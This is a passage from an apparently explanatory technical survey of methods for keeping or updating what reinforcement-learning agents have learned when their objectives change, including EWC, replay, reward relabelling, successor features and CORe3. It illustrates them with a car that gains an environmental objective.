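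Designers would benefit from knowing in advance how much a change will make an agent forget. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether forgetting depends on how much the new task differs from the old one. A tabular Q-learning agent learned to cross a network of paths in as few steps as possible, trained for another 2,500 episodes on an altered network, and was then tested on the original again. Across 100 trials at each of three network sizes, the change in the number of steps it needed ranged from almost zero to about 7,000. On the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar networks, fell by about half as the difference grew, and then rose again. Graham found no statistically significant effect of task difference on its own.

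This is weak evidence that the difference doesn't matter. Graham counted any change in the number of steps as forgetting, even an improvement, and the agent chose its moves partly at random during the test. With the thesis's settings (a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.1), an agent with perfect Q-values twenty steps from the goal would be only about 1.3 times as likely to step towards it as away from it. Much of the variation may therefore come from random moves. The map also changed in these trials, while the reward did not.

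### Penalties on changing important weights

One way to protect a network is to make its most important parameters harder to change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known version, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC). When training on task A ends, the algorithm records the value of every parameter and estimates how much the task depends on it. While learning task B, it then minimises

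L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

Here L_B is the error on the new task, θ_i is the current value of parameter i, and θ*_A,i is its value at the end of task A. F_i comes from the *Fisher information matrix* and measures how sharply the old error would rise if that parameter moved. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs on the parameters that matter more.

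In the toy network from earlier, the discomfort prediction depends on u but not on v, so EWC penalizes changes to u alone. This works as well as freezing u, and both predictions end up right. Penalizing changes to both parameters equally would make both predictions wrong. With a moderate penalty, for example, the network would predict 3.33 for discomfort instead of 2, and 4.67 for energy instead of 6.

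Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games, where playing all ten at human level earned the maximum total score of 10. The agent learned several games with EWC, but without it never learned to play more than one, and its total score stayed below 1. However, Meinert and colleagues point out that the complete system also relied on scheduled blocks of play, a module that recognised the current game, some parameters reserved for each game, and separate replay buffers.

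EWC has done less well in later comparisons. Nolle and colleagues added it to PPO in the parking task and measured how much success on earlier tasks changed, on average, between learning them and the end of training (backward transfer). Success fell by about 90 percentage points without EWC (−0.904) and still fell by about 76 with the best of five EWC settings (−0.764). The strongest EWC penalty also roughly halved how much early training helped with later tasks.

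A change of reward creates a further problem for EWC, because the parameters it protects may be the ones that have to change. At the speed bump, braking led coasting by 0.16 under the old reward and trails it by 0.17 under the new one. Suppose a single parameter p stores this lead, and write k for the penalty's strength, λF/2. If the new error is (p + 0.17)², training settles at

p = (−0.17 + 0.16k) / (1 + k)

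With k = 2, p is 0.05, so the car keeps braking no matter how long it trains. It switches to coasting only if k is below about 1.06. EWC cannot distinguish parameters that store driving skills from those that store outdated priorities.

### Replaying stored experience

With replay, the agent keeps training on its old experience along with the new, so there is no need to guess which parameters matter. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard method, CLEAR. Usually, half of each training batch is new and half comes from a buffer of old experience. Older versions of the policy chose the stored actions, so the algorithm corrects for the difference between those versions and the current policy. If the agent once chose an action with probability 0.4 and would now choose it with probability 0.2, that stored step counts for about half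 as much.

CLEAR also applies two *cloning* penalties to stored records. One keeps the current policy close to the policy that produced the record, and the other does the same for the value estimate. Rolnick and colleagues tested the method on an agent that practised three tasks in rotation in a simulated 3D world. The scores are averaged over all of training, so periods of forgetting lower them.

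| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| In rotation, no protection | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| In rotation, CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR, small buffer | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |

The small buffer kept a uniform random sample of all the agent's experience. It held 5 million of the 900 million steps, under 1%, and worked nearly as well as a buffer that held half of them. If SAC's buffer had sampled this way in the parking experiment, it would still have held about 250,000 steps of perpendicular parking at the end. CLEAR also outperformed EWC by a clear margin on a sequence of Atari games, although only EWC requires a signal when the task changes.

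Replay remains one of the stronger options, but Zuffer and colleagues note that its storage needs grow with the number of tasks and that keeping old data can raise privacy concerns, as a log of passengers' journeys would. Storing all past experience doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its skills either, since Nijjer's agent did so and still lost one.

### Relabelling old rewards

When only the reward changes, designers can relabel the replay buffer in the same way as the archive of journeys described earlier. Suppose the car always braked at bumps before the environmental objective arrived. Its buffer is full of braking records with a reward of 1.00. Under the new weights, the same braking is worth

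0.08 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.32 × 2.1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.60

The car now tries coasting, earns 0.77 and stores that. Assume that half of the braking records it trains on are old and half are new, and ignore later rewards for the moment. Training on squared error brings each estimate to the average of its labels:

| Action | Old label | New label | Estimate without relabelling | Estimate after relabelling |
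| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Coast | none stored | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Without relabelling, the car chooses to brake because the old records inflate the value of braking. After relabelling, it chooses to coast. The old records become useful again because they accurately show how braking affects speed, cost, comfort and energy use.

The agent's estimates of later rewards take longer to correct. A Q-learning target is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which the agent estimates with its current network. If that estimate is still 5 but should now be 4, the relabelled target for braking is 0.60 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.10 instead of 4.20. The error shrinks only as the agent relearns the later states, so designers need to relabel the whole buffer, not just the records from speed bumps.

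In *PEBBLE* (2021), the agent learns a reward function from a trainer's feedback, so the reward changes repeatedly during training. Relabelling all past experience with the new reward after every change made learning more stable and greatly improved performance. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) extends relabelling to agents with many possible reward functions, by working out which of them a stored attempt would have scored well on.

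CLEAR needs one more correction, because its buffer also stores the old policy's probabilities and value estimates. New reward labels don't change those. Suppose the old policy braked with probability 0.9 and coasted with 0.1, and the right policy is now the reverse. The cloning penalty on the policy is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76

and it would be zero if the car had not changed its behaviour at all. CLEAR gives this term a weight of only 0.01, so the new reward may well overcome it, but it still pulls the wrong way. Designers should switch off both cloning penalties wherever the new objective changes the best action. Rolnick and colleagues themselves say that some changes may call for algorithms that selectively forget skills as well as protect them.

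When logs lack the details needed for relabelling, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) offers an alternative for agents with world models. When the agent collects new experience, it discards old records of similar situations and keeps the rest. The method was designed for this kind of change, in which the rewards change and the dynamics stay the same, but only in places where exploring is easy, so it suits a local change better than a general one. If a car's new environmental objective applies everywhere, the car's records of snowy roads will keep the old rewards until it next drives on snow.

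### Frozen and masked sub-networks

A network can also keep old and new learning in separate parameters. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) did this for image recognition. After training on one task, the algorithm sets the smallest parameters to zero, often 50% or 75% of them, and briefly retrains the rest to recover the lost accuracy. It then freezes the retrained parameters and uses the zeroed ones for the next task. A *mask* records which parameters each task uses, and the network applies the current task's mask when it runs.

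The new task can use the frozen parameters but can't change them, so later training has no effect on the old task. Accuracy on the old task falls earlier, during pruning. Removing 75% of the parameters of a network that recognised everyday photographs raised its error rate from 28.42% to 30.87%. Mallya and Lazebnik then trained the network to recognise birds, cars and flowers in turn, with error rates 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points above those of separate networks. The combined network took up 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for four separate ones. The network eventually runs out of free parameters, though. If each task keeps half of those available to it, only an eighth are left after three tasks.

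Recent results for reinforcement learning are mixed. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods on a sequence of ten robot-arm tasks. PackNet forgot nothing, but its average performance was only 0.292 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it learned new tasks slightly worse than an agent that started afresh on each one. Ordinary training without protection averaged 0.020. A low forgetting score is hard to interpret without the performance score, because an agent that has learned almost nothing has little to forget. Another method in the comparison had a forgetting score of 0.010, but its average performance was also only 0.010.

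If only the reward changes, PackNet would keep the old policy under one mask and put the new one under another. The car could then brake at bumps with the first mask and coast with the second, but someone would have to choose between them because the network can't apply both at once. The old mask is therefore a good backup, much like a saved copy of the old policy. The new policy can reuse the frozen driving skills, but it will keep the ride comfortable only if its own training still rewards comfort.

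### World models that outlast a task

Sun and colleagues found that unprotected agents forgot one room while learning another. They designed DRAGO to protect an agent's world model when the reward changes but the dynamics don't, without keeping old data.

The first is rehearsal. A generative network learns to produce states and actions like those from earlier tasks, and a frozen copy of the old world model predicts what would follow. The new world model trains on these invented steps as well as real ones, with the loss

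error on real steps + λ × disagreement with the old model on invented steps

The generative network also trains on its own earlier output, so that it doesn't forget either.

The agent also has a second policy, the *reviewer*, which looks for places that the old model knew well and the new one does not. If e_old and e_new are the two models' prediction errors, the reviewer's reward simplifies to

1 / (1 + e_old) − α / (1 + e_new)

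Sun and colleagues set α to 0.5. The reviewer then earns 0.81 when the old model's error is 0.1 and the new model's is 4, compared with 0.45 when both errors are 0.1 and 0.10 when both are 4. It therefore moves toward whatever the new model is forgetting. The reviewer takes as many steps in the environment as the policy that does the task, which is easy in a simulator but a serious burden and a safety problem on a public road.

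The main test used two simulated robots, a "cheetah" and a "walker". After a sequence of tasks such as running and jumping, each agent had 20 episodes to learn a new task that combined earlier ones. DRAGO scored higher than EWC, ordinary continued training and training from scratch on six of the eight new tasks, though on two of those six its lead was smaller than the spread between runs. EWC scored highest on the remaining two tasks. When switching from jumping to running backwards, DRAGO scored 332, compared with 74 for continued training, 45 for training from scratch and 30 for EWC.

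For retention, a smaller experiment is more relevant. After the walker had learned four tasks, Sun and colleagues had it relearn the first three, with 40,000 steps for each:

| Earlier task | DRAGO | Ordinary continued training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run | 371 | 301 |
| Walk | 741 | 686 |
| Stand | 871 | 464 |

The agents had to relearn these tasks because DRAGO keeps only the model of the dynamics. It starts its policy, value estimates and reward predictions from scratch for every task. A car built this way would keep its model of how it rolls on a wet road but would have to learn comfortable driving again, which it could do only if it still received a reward for comfort. DRAGO also needs information about when the task changes. Sun and colleagues warn that the generative network's memories may become less distinct as tasks accumulate. Their task sequences were too short to test this.

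### Agents that can no longer learn

Loss of plasticity is the opposite failure, and it can leave an agent unable to learn the new objective. *AltNet* (2025) states that its precise cause is unknown, but there are several possible causes. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a shift in the data can push artificial neurons into *saturation*, where their output barely responds to their input, so training can hardly change them. Another possible cause is that networks can overfit to their earliest experience. Nolle and colleagues saw something similar when they reversed the order of the parking tasks. Agents that began with parallel parking did worse on the other three tasks than agents that began with perpendicular parking.

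The remedies either restrain the parameters throughout training or reset them periodically. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a standard range, reduces saturation. Periodic resets replace some or all of the parameters with new random values and let the agent relearn from its buffer. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss*, these two remedies improved final performance on two harder simulated-robot tasks but not on an easier one. With noisy observations, resets alone worked better than resets combined with layer normalisation, and their advantage grew as the noise increased.

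*Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) tested resets on six tasks whose dynamics or rewards changed during training. Resets raised the average return from 99 to 214 on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole while its motor weakens, but lowered the return from 945 to 911 on a task with a pendulum on an increasingly light cart. Each reset also restarted the agent's exploration, which otherwise faded early in training, so some of the CartPole gain may be unrelated to plasticity.

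If the reward has changed, an agent that relearns from its buffer after a reset will learn the old reward again unless someone has relabelled the old records. A full reset also leaves a deployed agent briefly incompetent. *AltNet* describes an existing method, Reset Deep Ensembles, that keeps several networks and resets them one at a time.

### Forgetting on purpose

Störck and colleagues go further and argue that an agent in a changing world should let its old estimates fade. In their method, the agent repeatedly picks states at random, whether or not it has visited them recently, and moves their Q-values towards a baseline b:

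new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) × old Q(s, a) + η × b

The rate η sets the speed of forgetting. When the agent stores its estimates in a table, an estimate it never refreshes moves halfway to the baseline after 46 of these updates at η = 0.015, the rate used for four of the six tasks. In a neural network, an extra term in the training loss has the same effect.

Their case rests on machines that wear out, such as factory transport systems whose bearings degrade. Past conditions never return there, and an old estimate can mislead the agent for as long as it survives. Their method improved on the unmodified algorithm in all six tasks. It had the best average rank among all the methods, though not by a statistically significant margin. In three of the tasks the reward itself switched, either between two boxes to pick up or between two landing pads for a spacecraft:

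| Task | Unmodified | Resets | Value decay | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two boxes | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Two landing pads, continuous control | −25.7 | −4.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Two landing pads, discrete control | −280.6 | 1.8 | 14.3 | 24.1 |

Value decay did well here, but the comparison leaves out relabelling, the most obvious alternative. In the box task, the buffer held a million steps and the target switched every 500,000, so after the first switch the agents were learning from records with contradictory rewards. The second switch made the first box the target again, so an agent that had kept its old policy could have reused it. The scores measure only the reward earned during training, not what any agent retained.

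Störck and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error of an estimate that the agent no longer refreshes, and show that this limit is smallest with either complete forgetting or none. Forgetting is better if the old estimate could be further from the truth than the baseline is. At the speed bump, the old value of braking is 1.00 and the correct new value is 0.60, so the old estimate is wrong by 0.40 and a baseline of 0 would be wrong by 0.60. For coasting, the errors are 0.07 and 0.77. By this test the car should keep both estimates. But the old estimates, though closer to the truth, now wrongly rank braking first, while resetting both to 0 would leave the car free to try both actions.

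The case for retention is strongest for rare situations and for rewards the agent can no longer observe. By December, value decay would have erased what the car learned about snow the previous winter, including skills that the new objective gave no reason to change. If the comfort sensor has failed, the car can't relearn comfort. *Reweighted Bellman Targets for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise that gives explicit weights to old and current value targets, but tests it only on tabular problems.

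When designers add a new moral objective, they can often avoid the dilemma by keeping the world model and the separate reward components, which are still accurate, and recomputing the value estimates that combined those components under the old weights. Value decay makes more sense when nobody can tell which estimates are out of date.

### Choosing a method

The most useful thing to keep is a log of past experience with a separate score for each objective, because designers can relabel it and use it as feedback on an objective that the car can no longer measure. Designers should also save a frozen copy of the old agent, whichever method they choose. None of the experiments above added a moral objective to a working agent, so these recommendations are partly a judgement based on what each method stores.

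| Old experience | Old objectives | Size of change | Suggested method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept, and detailed enough to score the new objective | Still measurable | Any | Relabel the whole buffer, then train on old and new records together |
| Kept, and detailed enough to score the new objective | No longer measurable | Any | Keep the stored scores for the lost objectives, and use a learned reward model to score new records |
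| Kept, but not detailed enough | Still measurable | Local | Discard old records of the affected situations as new ones arrive |
| Kept, but not detailed enough | Still measurable | General | Use the old records to train a world model, and learn the new reward from fresh experience |
| Not kept | Still measurable | Small | Continue training on all the objectives, with at most a weak EWC penalty |
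| Not kept | Still measurable | Large | Preserve the world model as DRAGO does, and train a new policy |
| Not kept | No longer measurable | Small | Try EWC, but expect limited protection |
| Not kept | No longer measurable | Large | Restore a way to measure the old objectives before retraining |

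## Learning a separate value estimate for each objective

Most of the methods in the previous section protect an agent that learns a single total value for each action. An agent can instead learn a separate Q-value for each objective and combine them only when it chooses an action. Designers can then add estimates for a new moral objective and leave the old ones alone, but only while the agent's policy stays the same, and a new objective is of little use unless it changes the policy.

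### Adding up the components

Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of d components and the agent follows a fixed policy. Every future reward is then the same weighted sum, so the discounted total splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = w₁ × Q₁(s, a) + w₂ × Q₂(s, a) + … + w_d × Q_d(s, a)

Here Q₁ is the discounted sum of future rewards for objective 1 alone, and the other components are defined the same way. The weights are not part of the estimates, so designers can change them without retraining anything. When designers add an objective, the agent learns one more component from the new rewards. The equation fails when objectives are combined using products or thresholds, because these rules don't distribute over a sum.

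In this example, a car drives down a street with an endless row of identical speed bumps and can only brake or coast. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every bump has a discounted total of 10. The car has learned to brake at every bump, so its comfort estimate for braking is 10 × 2.1 = 21. If it coasted at this bump and braked at every later one, its comfort would be 1.4 + 0.9 × 21 = 20.3. The table uses the rewards from the earlier speed bump example and the new weights.

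| Objective | Weight | Brake at every bump | Coast once, then brake | Coast at every bump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 0.08 | −4 | −3.8 | −2 |
| Cost saving | 0.40 | 4 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Comfort | 0.32 | 21 | 20.3 | 14 |
| Environment | 0.20 | −10 | −8.5 | 5 |
| Weighted total | | 6.00 | 6.17 | 7.72 |

Before the change, the car had estimates for the top three rows under its braking policy. Once it has learned the environment row for that policy, coasting leads 6.17 to 6.00, so the car switches to coasting without changing its estimates for the old objectives.

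### When the best policy changes

Once the car coasts at every bump, those estimates describe a policy it no longer follows. The estimated comfort of coasting is 20.3, but the true figure is now 14. The environment estimate is −8.5 instead of 5. The agent has to re-estimate every component under its new policy, including the old ones, so it still needs rewards for the old objectives.

The outdated estimates still favour the right action on the bumpy street, but they can mislead the car elsewhere. Suppose it reaches a junction where it can take either the bumpy street or a main road worth 7 under the new weights. The street would be worth 7.72 if the car coasted all the way, but it is worth at most 6.17 by the old estimates, so the car takes the main road. While the car avoids the street, it collects no experience there that could correct the mistake.

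An agent can overestimate what it will earn if it learns the best possible Q-values for each objective separately, as if that objective were the only one, and then adds them up. Abels and colleagues tried this in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and it performed poorly except where one objective outweighed all the others. Each estimate is based on the agent serving that objective alone from the next step on. On the bumpy street, the comfort estimate would be based on braking at every later bump, while the other three would be based on coasting. The weighted total for coasting would be 9.74, although no policy can earn more than 7.72 there, so the car would choose the street even over a main road worth 9.

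### Successor features and stored policies

An agent can avoid some of this relearning if it keeps its old policies. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a list of features φ, such as whether the agent has picked up an object of a certain kind. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The *successor features* ψ of an action are the expected discounted sums of the features under a given policy, so the Q-value is

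Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

where the dot means multiplying each successor feature by its weight and adding the results. If the features are the rewards for the separate objectives, the successor features are simply the per-objective Q-values in the table above.

When the weights change, the agent can evaluate each stored policy under the new weights with this one multiplication. It then applies *generalized policy improvement*, scoring each action by its highest value under any stored policy and choosing the action with the highest score.

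Suppose fuel was once expensive and the car learned to coast at every bump. It stored that policy alongside the braking one, and it has since learned the environment component for both. At the junction, it finds the 7.72 and takes the bumpy street without further learning. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored estimates are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state. It can be better than all of them when different policies are best in different states. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε / (1 − γ).

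The stored policies don't change, so their estimates for the old objectives stay valid as long as the environment behaves the same way. A new objective requires one new component for each stored policy. The agent could learn these components from a relabelled archive if the archive covers what those policies do. If the car gets softer brakes, though, all the stored estimates go out of date. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) notes that most earlier work changed only the reward, and warns that learning can become unstable when the dynamics change as well.

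In one experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. The value of each kind of object changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks. The agent stored a new set of successor features for each task. Its average return was more than double that of an agent that reused old policies in a simpler way, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. Storage grows with every task, so Barreto and colleagues suggest adding a policy only when the new task's reward weights are far enough from those already covered.

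### When the existing features cannot express the new objective

The environmental score may not be a weighted sum of speed, cost saving and comfort. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the guarantee to this case. Let r be the new reward, r_i a reward that the features can express, and r_j the reward for which the agent learned stored policy j. The agent's loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

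2 / (1 − γ) × (‖r − r_i‖ + min_j ‖r_i − r_j‖ + ε)

where each pair of double bars stands for the largest difference between two rewards in any state and action. The first difference is the cost of having the wrong features, and the second is the cost of having no stored policy for a similar task.

Suppose the best mixture of speed, cost saving and comfort misses the environmental score by up to 0.5. With a weight of 0.2 on that score, the total reward is off by up to 0.1. Even if the other terms are zero, the loss at γ = 0.9 could be as high as 2. On the bumpy street, braking forever instead of coasting loses only 1.72, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a car that ignores the new objective.

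In practice the damage can be smaller than the bound allows. Barreto and colleagues trained an agent to collect four types of object in a simulated 3D room. One version of the agent had features that could express only tasks in which the third and fourth types had the same value. On tasks where the values differed, this version did worse in some cases, but usually not by much.

Even when the agent can express the new reward, its stored policies may be too limited to earn it. If touching an object was bad in every earlier task, the best policy each time was to stand still, and no combination of such policies will collect objects once they become valuable. A car whose stored policies all brake at bumps has the same problem. The solution was to have the agent start from the combined policy, learn a new one specialised for the current task, and store it. This version outperformed the others on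 almost all the test tasks.

Designers who can measure the new objective should add it as a feature instead of approximating it. Having a network learn its own features from camera images is riskier. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* that the usual training loss has a useless solution. If γ is 0.9, the network can set every feature to 1 and every successor feature to 10 in all situations. The loss is then zero, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, but the features no longer distinguish one situation from another. Their method avoids this by training the network to predict rewards and Q-values, which it can't do with constant features. Measured rewards used as features can't collapse this way because the network doesn't set them.

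General-purpose features might one day cover objectives that nobody foresaw. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) derives features from how situations follow one another under a fixed reference policy. On average, each feature shrinks by a constant factor λ with every step, so its expected discounted sum is its current value times 1 / (1 − γλ), or 1.82 times that value when λ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The agent can then adapt to a new reward by fitting a weighted sum of the features to it, without a replay buffer. But the resulting values are for the reference policy, so they go out of date as the agent's behaviour diverges from that policy, just as the braking estimates did.

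### Networks that take the weights as an input

Storing a separate set of estimates for every policy takes a lot of memory. The *conditioned network* in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes the current objective weights as an input along with the state, and returns one Q-value per objective for each action. A single network can then represent the braking policy for one set of weights and the coasting policy for another, even when the road looks the same.

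Training only on the current weights would let the network forget how to act under earlier ones. So for every stored step, the algorithm sums two errors, one for the current weights and one for a set of weights drawn at random from those the agent has encountered.

If the replay buffer holds only recent trips, the agent can learn little from it about objectives that have recently had low weights. Abels and colleagues added a second buffer that keeps whole trips and favours those whose returns differ most from one another. They tested the agents on Minecart, a simulation in which the agent uses a cart to mine and sell two kinds of ore while trying to save fuel. The weights changed abruptly every 50,000 steps. The table gives the average *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible weighted return, over the last 250,000 steps.

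| Agent | Recent experience only | With the diverse buffer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network, without weights as an input | 0.275 | 0.207 |
| Conditioned network | 0.184 | 0.068 |
| Conditioned network, trained on current weights only | 0.316 | 0.088 |
| A separate network for each stored policy | 0.139 | 0.063 |

Without the diverse buffer, the conditioned network did worse than the plain one unless it also trained on old weights, so taking the weights as an input does not by itself prevent forgetting. Separate networks eventually did as well but learned more slowly. When the weights kept shifting gradually, the separate networks never had time to learn, and their regret over the whole run was 0.718, compared with 0.222 for the conditioned network.

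Designers still have to fix the list of objectives in advance. They could include a spare output for a fourth objective, but the network would learn nothing useful for it until someone supplied rewards for that objective.

### CORe3: a new head for each objective

CORe3, the method of Li and colleagues, removes this restriction. Their agent faces a series of tasks, each with its own set of objectives. It receives rewards only for the current task's objectives, but they evaluate it on every objective it has encountered so far. Their example of this is a lane-keeping car after its sensors fail.

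The network has a shared part, which processes the state, the action and the objectives' weights, and a separate small output network, or *head*, for each objective. The algorithm adds a head for each new objective. The list of weights also grows, so a recurrent network first condenses it into a fixed-length summary. The agent trains on randomly drawn weights, which prepares it for many trade-offs between the objectives.

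A head for comfort is useful only if it is trained, so CORe3 also learns a *reward model*, which predicts the reward for each objective from the state and action. This model also has a shared part and one head per objective, plus a head that predicts the next state to help the shared part learn how the world works. At each training step, the algorithm uses the measured reward where there is one and the predicted reward otherwise.

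Suppose the comfort sensor has failed and the car coasts over a bump. The car measures rewards of −0.2 for speed, 0.6 for cost saving and 0.5 for the environment. If the reward model predicts a comfort reward of 1.3, the car trains on (−0.2, 0.6, 1.3, 0.5). The true comfort reward was 1.4, so the weighted total used for training is 0.74 instead of 0.77. With the reward model, the agent can re-estimate comfort under its new policy, which it couldn't do with the old Q-values alone.

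CORe3 empties its replay buffer at the start of every task, so only its reward model retains information about lost rewards. The model's heads for those rewards stay frozen, but its shared part keeps changing as it learns the new ones. This could be a weakness, since Nijjer's experiments showed that a frozen part of an agent can fail when the representations feeding it change. Li and colleagues report that these changes did not make their reward model less accurate.

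### How much a wrong prediction can cost

Li and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If no predicted reward is ever off by more than δ, the best policy for the predicted rewards falls short of the truly best policy by at most

2δ / (1 − γ)

The weights sum to 1, so the weighted reward is also off by at most δ at each step, and the discounted total is off by at most δ / (1 − γ). In the worst case, the model's estimate is too low by that much for the best policy and too high by the same amount for the chosen one, which gives the factor of 2.

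With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit on the loss is 2. The car would lose only 1.72 by braking at every bump, so this limit doesn't guarantee that it will learn to coast. The error δ would have to stay below 0.086 to guarantee that. If γ is 0.99, the limit for an error of 0.1 rises to 20.

The limit is tighter when only one objective lacks a signal. If the model has to predict only comfort, which has a weight of 0.32, an error of 0.1 changes the weighted reward by 0.032, and the limit drops to 0.64. But δ is the largest error across all states and actions, and nobody can measure it once the sensor is gone.

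### Results on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues built four tests from standard simulations. In Fruit Tree Navigation (FTN), the agent descends a branching tree to a fruit and receives the fruit's six nutrients as rewards. Grid has five goal positions. Ant is a simulated robot whose five objectives are to save energy and to move in each of four directions. Hopper is a one-legged robot whose objectives are to save energy, move forwards, move backwards, jump high and stay low. Each agent went through five tasks with two objectives each, for 100,000 steps per task in FTN and 500,000 in the other tests.

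The experiments compared CORe3 with versions of EWC and CLEAR and with plain fine-tuning, which is CORe3 without the predicted rewards. An "oracle" version received the true rewards for every objective. The figures below are averages over five runs. Hypervolume measures how good a range of trade-offs the agent can offer, and is scaled here so that fine-tuning always scores 1.

| Hypervolume | Fine-tuning | EWC | CLEAR | CORe3 | Oracle |
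| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTN | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Grid | 1.00 | 2.26 | 4.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| Ant | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.03 | 8.23 | 7.84 |

Backward transfer is negative when later learning has damaged earlier performance:

| Backward transfer | Fine-tuning | EWC | CLEAR | CORe3 | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
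| FTN | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Grid | −0.44 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Ant | −0.27 | −0.35 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Hopper | −0.40 | −0.37 | −0.38 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

CORe3 forgot far less than fine-tuning on all four benchmarks. Both used the same expandable network, so the predicted rewards must account for the difference.

CORe3's average hypervolume was 3.93, which is 77% higher than the 2.22 of CLEAR, its best competitor. The headline figure of 171% is the difference in percentage points between their average improvements over fine-tuning, 293% for CORe3 and 122% for CLEAR. About nine-tenths of that difference comes from Hopper. Without Hopper, CORe3's lead over CLEAR would be 22 percentage points, and on Grid and Ant its lead is smaller than the spread between runs.

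Even the Hopper result is less dramatic than it looks, because hypervolume multiplies the objectives together. With five objectives, returns about 52% higher on each would raise the hypervolume from 1 to 8.23.

CLEAR's results were weaker even though it kept its old records. To explain this, Li and colleagues point out that its buffer contains no examples of trade-offs between objectives from different tasks. A record from the first task has scores for only that task's two objectives, so the agent can't learn from it how to balance one of them against an objective from the fourth task. Relabelling the records with scores for every objective would fill that gap, but the comparison did not include an agent that did this.

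Earlier learning also helped with new objectives. In one Ant task, the agent had already learned to move the robot in one direction and had to learn to move it in another. CORe3 began the task with better trade-offs than an agent trained from scratch reached by the end, probably because it had already learned to control the robot's legs. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can use its existing skills to learn a new objective while still pursuing the old ones. But none of the objectives was moral, and all the trade-offs were weighted sums.

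### Utility-based soft masking

People's preferences often can't be expressed as a weighted sum of objectives. Deschamps and colleagues describe a passenger who normally wants a high level of comfort before any extra speed, but then learns of an emergency and needs to arrive as fast as possible. Their 2026 method, utility-based soft masking, lets one fixed-size network switch between such preferences. The agent has access to the current utility function but keeps no record of earlier ones.

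The method turns the utility function into a *mask*, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the network's parameters. It first rescales each objective so that the worst possible return is 0 and the best is 1. It then divides the range of each objective into r equal parts. With d objectives this gives r^d cells, and the method averages the utility over each cell. Finally it lays these averages out in a row, adds ones until there is a number for every parameter in the layer, and multiplies:

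output = σ((M ⊙ W) × input + b)

Here W holds the layer's parameters, M is the mask, and b is a set of constants. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and σ is the layer's usual non-linear function.

For example, a layer might have six parameters, two objectives and r = 2. The passenger's normal utility is 1 if comfort and speed are both in the upper half of their ranges, and 0 otherwise. In the emergency, the utility is 1 whenever speed is in the upper half of its range.

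| Parameter | Cell it stands for | Normal mask | Emergency mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Low comfort, low speed | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Low comfort, high speed | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | High comfort, low speed | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | High comfort, high speed | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | None (padding) | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | None (padding) | 1 | 1 |

Parameter 2 is active only in the emergency, while parameters 4 to 6 are used for both preferences. Similar utility functions produce similar masks, so they share most of what the agent has learned. Utility functions that change smoothly produce masks with values between 0 and 1, which reduce a parameter's effect without switching it off.

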